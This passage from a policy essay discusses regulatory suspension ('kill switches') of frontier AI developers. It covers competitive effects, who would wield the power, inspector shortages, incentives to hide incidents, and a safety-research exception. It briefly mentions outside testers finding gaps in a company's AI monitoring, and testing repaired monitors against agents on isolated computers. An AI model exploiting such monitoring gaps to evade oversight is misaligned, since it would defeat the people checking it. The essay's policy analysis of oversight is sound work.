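Competition is a more serious problem. CEPA warned that Chinese companies were gaining ground, and IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reported that the June order strengthened European politicians' calls for their own AI systems. If a developer is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival (an invented figure), a 45-day suspension would erase a quarter of that lead. A suspension as long as the one in New York would last three times as long as the lead and erase all of it.

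Domestic rivals would gain from a suspension too, but that helps make the threat effective, and the same law would apply to them. If several companies had the same fault, the regulator could suspend them together. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments need to be able to stop several companies at once. Domestic law cannot stop a foreign competitor, however. The best available response is to keep suspensions short and inspections fast, which only partly addresses the problem.

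Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the government's approach could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Every model has flaws, so a standard under which a single jailbreak is enough to justify a halt would have that effect. Requiring the regulator to show that a company skipped its own review would avoid this problem, because a careful company can make sure it completes the review.

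### Who would hold the power

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that proposals for AI kill switches are dangerously unclear about who would use them, what they would shut off and when. A supporter of earlier efforts at AI oversight shares this concern in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, calling export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had.

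Days before the order arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting officials block a model's release if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein recounts. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the tests would be mandatory and cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The proposal concerns deployment, so extending it to training and internal use is an inference.

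OHRP's legal text offers little protection against political misuse, since it lists no grounds for restricting an assurance. The office is restrained mostly by its habit of publishing detailed findings that others can check, and an AI law should require such publication. The Kill Switch Act has only partial safeguards. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, and a court could review it, but the first appeal would go back to the secretary, and the company's nonpublic submissions would be exempt from public records laws. A president determined to punish a company could still find an excuse to inspect it, but published findings, an independent panel and a quick court hearing would make that excuse harder to sustain.

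Expertise is scarce, and a new agency could easily end up as short of staff as OHRP. The select agent program had a milder version of the problem. According to GAO, the number of high-containment laboratories registered with the CDC rose from 415 to 1,362 between 2004 and 2008, while the number of CDC inspectors rose from 25 to 28. The average went from about 17 laboratories per inspector to 49.

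There are far fewer frontier developers than research institutions, which would make inspection easier. Much of the work would also not require the skill to build a frontier model, because an inspector can check whether a board approved a training run or whether monitoring was on without it. For harder questions, the agency could hire outside testers, like those who found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The agency should pay them itself, since testers who depend on the company for income have a reason to be lenient.

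### Hidden incidents and stalled safety work

A harsh sanction gives companies a reason to hide what went wrong. Texas A&M kept quiet about its infected worker for 14 months, and experts told GAO that many laboratory incidents probably go unreported. The figures from the worked example show how strong the temptation could be. Suppose that a developer thinks it has a 30% chance of being caught if it says nothing:

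- If every report leads to a $2.25 billion suspension, silence is cheaper unless the fine for hiding an incident exceeds $5.25 billion. Only then does 30% of the suspension and fine together exceed $2.25 billion.
- If a prompt report leads to a suspension only 10% of the time, reporting costs $225 million on average. Silence costs $675 million even with no fine, provided that a company caught hiding an incident is always suspended.

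So leniency toward companies that report does more than a large fine. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that reported 14 months late would owe at most about $850 million, at $2 million a day. That is far too little in the first case, but the bill lets the secretary consider voluntary disclosure when setting a penalty. Discovery also depends on people outside the company's management. A watchdog group exposed Texas A&M, and insiders prompted the suspensions in Illinois and Tulsa. Legal protection for employees who report incidents would raise the 30% chance of discovery.

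The last objection is that a suspension would also stop safety research. The June order did this on a small scale by locking out Anthropic's foreign employees. The obvious answer is an exception for safety work, similar to OHRP's exception for enrolled participants.

The exception is easy to abuse. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes a better product, so a suspended company would have an incentive to call such work safety research. The regulator could approve projects individually, cap their total computing at perhaps 5% of what the company used before the order, and forbid the company from selling the resulting models until the suspension ends. Some projects would still need the newest agents, because testing whether a repaired monitor catches an agent requires running that agent. The company would have to run those tests on isolated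 computers while an outside monitor watches.
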